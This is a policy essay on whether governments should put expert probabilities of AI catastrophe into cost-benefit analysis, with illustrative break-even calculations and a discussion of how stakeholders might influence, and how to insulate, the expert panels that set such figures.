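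His main argument is that officials can't avoid relying on a probability by refusing to state one. A person at a crosswalk has to cross or wait, and either choice implies a view of the traffic. An official who does nothing about a risk is likewise betting that action isn't worth the cost. He rejects the main alternative, the precautionary principle, which calls for action against extreme threats even when nobody can estimate their probability. AI might cure diseases or destroy humanity, and an official can't use the principle to decide whether building it or banning it is riskier.

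Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, attributes the neglect of catastrophic risks more to procedure than to method, because the White House mostly reviews rules that agencies have already proposed. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, even without special concern for the distant future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, describes a calculation by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. If the United States values a life at $10 million, it should pay $100,000 to cut one person's risk of death by 1 percentage point. For 340 million Americans that comes to $34 trillion, roughly a year of the country's output.

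Phillips-Robins doesn't fully trust these calculations, because a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss can outweigh any ordinary benefit. A program with almost no chance of preventing extinction could then rank above one that would certainly save thousands of people from air pollution. He would therefore require agencies to make a convincing case in words as well.

### The case that the estimates are too unreliable

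Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept forecasts of AI extinction as an academic exercise but don't want governments to act on them. They argue that a government has to be able to explain why it restricts people's freedom, and that nobody can explain these numbers well enough to justify a restriction.

Car insurers can defend an estimate by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable record or theory, so they must rely on their own judgement. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe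 present technology and not the future systems that worry people.

A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never reports less than 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse. An expert could therefore exaggerate very small risks for a whole career, whether from conviction or to please a sponsor, without it showing in her record.

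They suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a high estimate has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. They set aside the possibility of underestimates because, they say, people who call for restrictions have to justify their numbers. That is reasonable while the numbers are used only to argue for restrictions. In a cost-benefit analysis, a low figure could defeat a rule, so it would need as much scrutiny as a high one.

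Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a complement to scenarios and as a way to track who forecasts AI progress accurately. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, the essay's claim that restricting AI would probably increase it is also hard to defend.

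### What US, UK and EU rules require

US presidents have required cost-benefit analysis of major rules since 1981. McCabe (2026), who helped write EPA rules under President Obama, notes in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* that the order still in force dates from 1993. The order tells agencies to include effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider".

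The White House budget office, OMB (2023), issued a new edition of the detailed guidance, Circular A-4, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 edition. Under that edition, an agency must formally analyse the uncertainty if a rule's effects reach $1 billion a year. If it can't value an important benefit, it should calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. Drawing on his review of the 2023 draft, Cordes (2026) argues in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the guidance still needs updating.

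An agency can also drop a number altogether, without asking a scientist to change an estimate. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing smog and fine particles while it considered other methods. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports EPA's stated reason, which was that the old figures conveyed more certainty than was warranted. It adds that the Clean Air Act doesn't make EPA's limits depend on comparing costs with benefits. McCabe objects that officials now see the costs in dollars without the benefits. An AI catastrophe figure would be far more uncertain than estimates of air pollution's effects, so an administration that disliked it could remove it on the same grounds.

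UK officials must follow the government's *Green Book* (2026) when they assess the costs and benefits of regulation. They have to calculate "switching values", the points at which a change in an assumption would reverse the conclusion, and should also consider rare, extreme outcomes such as a pandemic. They must not reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs is below some threshold.

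European Commission staff follow the Better Regulation Guidelines of 2021, which have them compare options for effectiveness, efficiency and coherence with other policies, and put money values on the effects where they can. EU law also recognises the precautionary principle, which lets lawmakers act before scientists can estimate a risk and applies mainly to health and the environment. A catastrophe figure would probably carry less weight in the EU than in the United States.

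### The 1 percent for catastrophe in the UK discount rate

Britain already has an official number for "catastrophic risk", though it isn't specific to AI. Under HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), officials reduce the value of most future costs and benefits by 3.5 percent a year. One percentage point of this covers unpredictable events such as natural disasters, and includes a small premium because most projects pay off best when the economy does well. A benefit of £1,000 in 30 years is worth £356 today, but would be worth £477 without that percentage point.

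If the 1 percent were the yearly chance of a catastrophe, Britain would be assuming a 26 percent chance of one within 30 years. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) found that the figure combines existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified amounts. They recommended keeping the 1 percent but justifying it only by the link between projects' benefits and the state of the economy. They proposed a much lower discount rate for projects whose benefits come in a disaster, such as pandemic preparations.

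A UK government policy paper explains that a higher catastrophe allowance in the discount rate implies consuming more now, because the future is less secure. If officials added the risk of AI catastrophe to the discount rate, the later benefits of an AI safety rule would look smaller. If they instead counted that risk as the harm the rule prevents, the rule would look better. An opponent of the rule could therefore accept a high probability of catastrophe and argue that it belongs in the discount rate.

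The 1 percent applies to roads, hospitals and regulations alike, so no single industry has much reason to contest it. The AI industry would have more reason to contest a figure that decided whether one expensive AI rule was adopted.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule on advanced AI would cost firms $10 billion a year and remove a tenth of the yearly risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe.

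yearly benefit = yearly probability of catastrophe × 0.1 × $100 trillion

At a probability of 0.01 percent a year, the benefit is $1 billion and the rule fails the cost-benefit test. At 1 percent, the benefit is $100 billion and the rule passes. The rule breaks even at 0.1 percent a year, or about 7 percent between now and 2100, because the benefit then equals the $10 billion cost.

Most of the published estimates are cumulative probabilities through 2100. The table spreads each group's median evenly over the years its question covered and applies the example's $100 trillion loss to every group, although the questions described different events.

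| Respondents and event | Total | Per year | Yearly benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecasters, existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.29% | $29 billion |
| AI specialists, a tenth of humanity killed | 12% | 0.16% | $16 billion |
| AI researchers, extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 0.05% | $5 billion |
| AI specialists, extinction | 3% | 0.04% | $4 billion |
| Superforecasters, a tenth of humanity killed | 2.1% | 0.03% | $2.7 billion |
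| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.005% | $0.5 billion |
| Sceptical forecasters, existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 0.002% | $0.16 billion |

The rule passes on two of the seven medians. An equally effective rule would pass on all seven if it cost less than $160 million a year and fail on all seven if it cost more than $29 billion. Between those costs, the result depends on whom the government asks and how it words the question. A policy that makes sense across the whole range, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise, therefore has to be cheap or unusually effective.

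### Why pressure would probably follow

The argument that a catastrophe figure would draw the same pressure as a toxicity value rests on three claims:

- Large sums would turn on the figure.
- The estimates depend on judgement, which leaves room to move them.
- Parties with a stake can reach the experts.

In the example, firms would save $10 billion a year if the panel's estimate fell from 0.12 to 0.09 percent. EPA's 2024 chemical plant rule cost $150 million a year, and one company spent years disputing a toxicity value the rule relied on. But the choice of probability affects large sums only when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even value, which depends on how officials count the loss. At $10 million a life, $100 trillion equals only 10 million deaths. The next table keeps the rule's cost and effect the same and changes the loss.

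| What officials count | Loss | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| The example's assumption | $100 trillion | 0.1% |
| Deaths of a tenth of Americans | $340 trillion | 0.03% |
| Extinction, at Richard Posner's minimum estimate | $600 trillion | 0.017% |
| Deaths of a tenth of humanity | $8,000 trillion | 0.00125% |

Phillips-Robins cites the figure from Posner, a judge and legal scholar. In the last row, even the sceptical forecasters' estimate would justify the rule, so firms would gain little by arguing over the probability. They would do better to dispute the loss, the rule's effect, or whether to count people abroad. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 directs agencies to focus on effects on people in the United States, whereas LawAI praised the 2023 revision for considering global effects. Switching editions could therefore change the break-even value more than 20-fold without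 any change in the probability.

There is strong evidence that a panel would have room to adjust the figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, found no standard method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so each estimate reflects one person's view of timelines, technical difficulty and governance. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates gave a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, while the contest used a range of 7 to 35 percent. He argued that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Online commenters on the essay disputed his choice of average, and one thought there were reasonable arguments for more than one kind.

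The method of combining expert estimates could decide whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. If three experts put the yearly probability of catastrophe at 0.01, 0.05 and 1 percent, the ordinary average is 0.35 percent, which makes the example's rule worth $35 billion a year. The middle estimate makes it worth $5 billion. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three and takes the cube root, makes it worth $8 billion. A toxicologist who changes a curve has to defend the change against the animal data, but a panel choosing among these methods would have only the experts' opinions to check its choice against.

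Still, outsiders may find it hard to change those opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament, who found that few participants changed their minds even though they could earn money by persuading others. A party that wanted a different number would probably get further by influencing who joins the panel than by arguing with its members.

Governments and developers could easily gain access to the experts. Governments have a say in who joins the existing panels, and many independent testers depend on the developers whose models they examine. But the experiment on IPCC authors suggests that access doesn't always produce bias. The risk would be greater if a law required developers to estimate the probability of catastrophe for their own models, as the bank rules did for loans.

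People would therefore probably try to influence the figure for rules whose cost falls within the disputed range, but it is much less certain that they would succeed against an independent panel.

### Objections to the prediction

Pressure would come from both directions and might cancel out. Developers facing the rule would want a low figure. AI safety campaigners, companies that sell testing, and an agency that had spent years on the rule would want a high one. Large developers might also welcome a costly rule that hurt smaller rivals more. But developers would be better informed than the other side, because they control the models. Opposing pressures can also lead an agency to give no figure, as in the Atomic Energy Commission's 1965 letter to Congress.

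AI experts already face pressure from employers, funders and colleagues, but for now anyone can interpret their estimates freely. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, put her probability of doom at 15 percent and called this optimistic, which puzzled experts. A cost-benefit formula would use the 15 percent figure regardless of how she described it.

The best evidence of what official use adds to existing incentives comes from German banks, whose estimates were roughly a quarter lower where they affected capital requirements. A cut of that size would reverse the decision in the example only if the panel's original estimate were between 0.1 and 0.13 percent. The AI specialists' estimate of 0.16 percent would still pass after the cut. The superforecasters' estimate for the same event is about one-sixth of the specialists', so the choice of experts could matter far more than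 any bias from official use.

Another objection, based on Phillips-Robins's point about implicit probabilities, is that an agency that published no figure would still be using a hidden one. On the example's assumptions, an agency that refused the rule would be acting as if the probability were below 0.1 percent. That inference isn't secure, since the agency might doubt that the rule would work or that it had the legal power to adopt it. Without a published figure, lobbyists would have less reason to press scientists and would work on ministers and agency heads, who are supposed to answer for political choices, but the public would have no number to check. California's scientists could find weaknesses in EPA's formaldehyde memorandum because EPA had published its calculation.

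No US, UK or EU rule makes a decision depend on a single probability. Under a regulation that the US Department of Transportation issued in April 2026, for example, the agency must either carry out a cost-benefit analysis or explain why none is warranted, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). It can adopt a rule that fails the analysis if it gives reasons. A catastrophe figure would therefore have less binding force than a grade from the Preventive Services Task Force. That should reduce the pressure but is unlikely to remove it, because an agency that overrides its own analysis risks a lawsuit. Governments have also pressed for changes in IPCC summaries and the Doing Business rankings, though neither had legal force.

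### Changing the figure through the question

Before any expert gave an estimate, parties could influence the result by shaping what the panel was asked. The obvious target is the definition of "catastrophe". In the first table, the AI specialists' median justifies the rule if catastrophe means killing a tenth of humanity, but not if it means extinction.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) shows how to avoid a less obvious error, which is to count only the existential outcomes that happen together with a large catastrophe. The total probability also includes those that happen without one, for example if people gradually and permanently lose control of their future. Suppose the first part is 0.08 percent a year and the second is 0.04. The total, 0.12 percent, justifies the rule in the example. If an agency asked only about sudden catastrophes, it would get 0.08 percent and reject the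 rule. The narrower question might be sensible for a rule on weapons or cyberattacks, so a party that wanted it for other reasons would have a respectable argument.

The choice of time span also leaves room for judgment. The specialists' 12 percent comes to 0.16 percent a year if the risk is constant until 2100. If all the risk falls within the next 20 years, it is about 0.64 percent a year and the rule is worth $64 billion annually. If none of it falls before 2050, a strictly yearly calculation gives the rule no benefit today, even if preparations have to start now. The AI researchers gave the same median, 5 percent, whether or not the question had a 100-year limit, which suggests that their answers contain little information about timing. An agency that needed yearly figures would have to make its own assumptions about timing.

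A panel also has to decide what would happen without the rule. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI with asteroids, where scientists can estimate the danger if nobody intervenes and then ask what a defence would achieve. AI companies make their systems more controllable in ordinary product development, so it is unclear what AI progress without safety work would look like. A developer could argue that its voluntary measures had already removed most of the risk the rule was meant to reduce, and outsiders would struggle to check the claim.

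Of these decisions, the choice of experts has the largest effect. Suppose a panel of nine is made up of AI specialists and superforecasters, and each member holds their own group's median estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity. The example's rule passes with five specialists and fails with four, whether the panel reports its average or its middle estimate. The choice of members could therefore change the result without anyone persuading a member to change an estimate. Both groups have a reasonable claim to the seats. The specialists know the technology better, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which trained forecasters did better than subject experts.

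### Protections for the panel and its number

Publishing a range protects the scientists from pressure more than it protects the decision. It lets a panel report real disagreement and gives others less reason to push for a small change in the central estimate. But if the range runs from 0.002 to 0.29 percent, an official can get any answer to the example by choosing a value within it. EPA's short-lived 2021 assessment of PFBS had this fault. Officials should therefore publish the break-even probability beside the range and explain why they think the truth lies above or below it. The UK requirement to calculate switching values already covers the break-even figure. A range can also be too narrow, as reviewers found with the 1975 reactor study, and give false reassurance.

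Anonymous individual estimates would address a different problem, the fear of retaliation or of looking biased. If employers and governments can't tell which member gave which figure, they can't reward or punish anyone for it. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from one IPCC author's remark about retaliation and from the economic models of reputation. But anonymity would also protect a member who shaded her estimate to please a sponsor. A panel could publish its members' names and financial interests, and separately publish each estimate and its reasoning without a name. On a small panel, colleagues might still guess who wrote what.

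There is better support for fixing the methods beforehand. Forensic experts showed less bias on the more factual scale, and World Bank staff had no written rules to cite against their managers. For an AI figure, the panel would need to define the event, the period and the baseline, and choose the kind of average and the mix of experts. It should do so before anyone knows the cost of the proposed rule, because that cost determines the break-even probability.

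This protection has a particular weakness for AI because the main groups' approximate views are already public, so whoever picks the mix of experts can predict the answer. Advance approval also failed to prevent the German banks' low estimates. One remedy would be to require two panels, chosen by different bodies, to answer the same question separately. If their answers differed by a factor of six, officials would at least know that the result depended on who chose the panel.

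Publishing dissent takes little effort, and it has helped outsiders challenge EPA's decisions on formaldehyde and fine particles, though it did not stop the agency from making those decisions. Dissent can also help an official who wants to ignore a panel and needs only one respectable member who disagrees. Publishing each member's reasons and the number who share them would make it harder to present a lone dissenter as half the field.

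Separating the panel from the agency that writes the rule has the longest record, with mixed results. IRIS values survived years of industry challenges, but a single memo could end the programme because its scientists and EPA's rule-writers reported to the same head. The US nuclear regulator disowned the summary of its accident study only after Congress had separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Phillips-Robins's plan would offer little separation, since each agency would collect the expert estimates for its own field.

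The review of Britain's discount rate suggests another arrangement. The Treasury commissioned outside economists, who published their recommendations under their own names and stated that the Treasury had not endorsed them. They proposed one schedule for every department, reviewed at least every five years. A catastrophe figure set on a fixed timetable for all AI rules would be harder to adjust to suit a particular rule. It would also attract much more pressure, because every company that expected to face an AI rule would have a stake in the same number.
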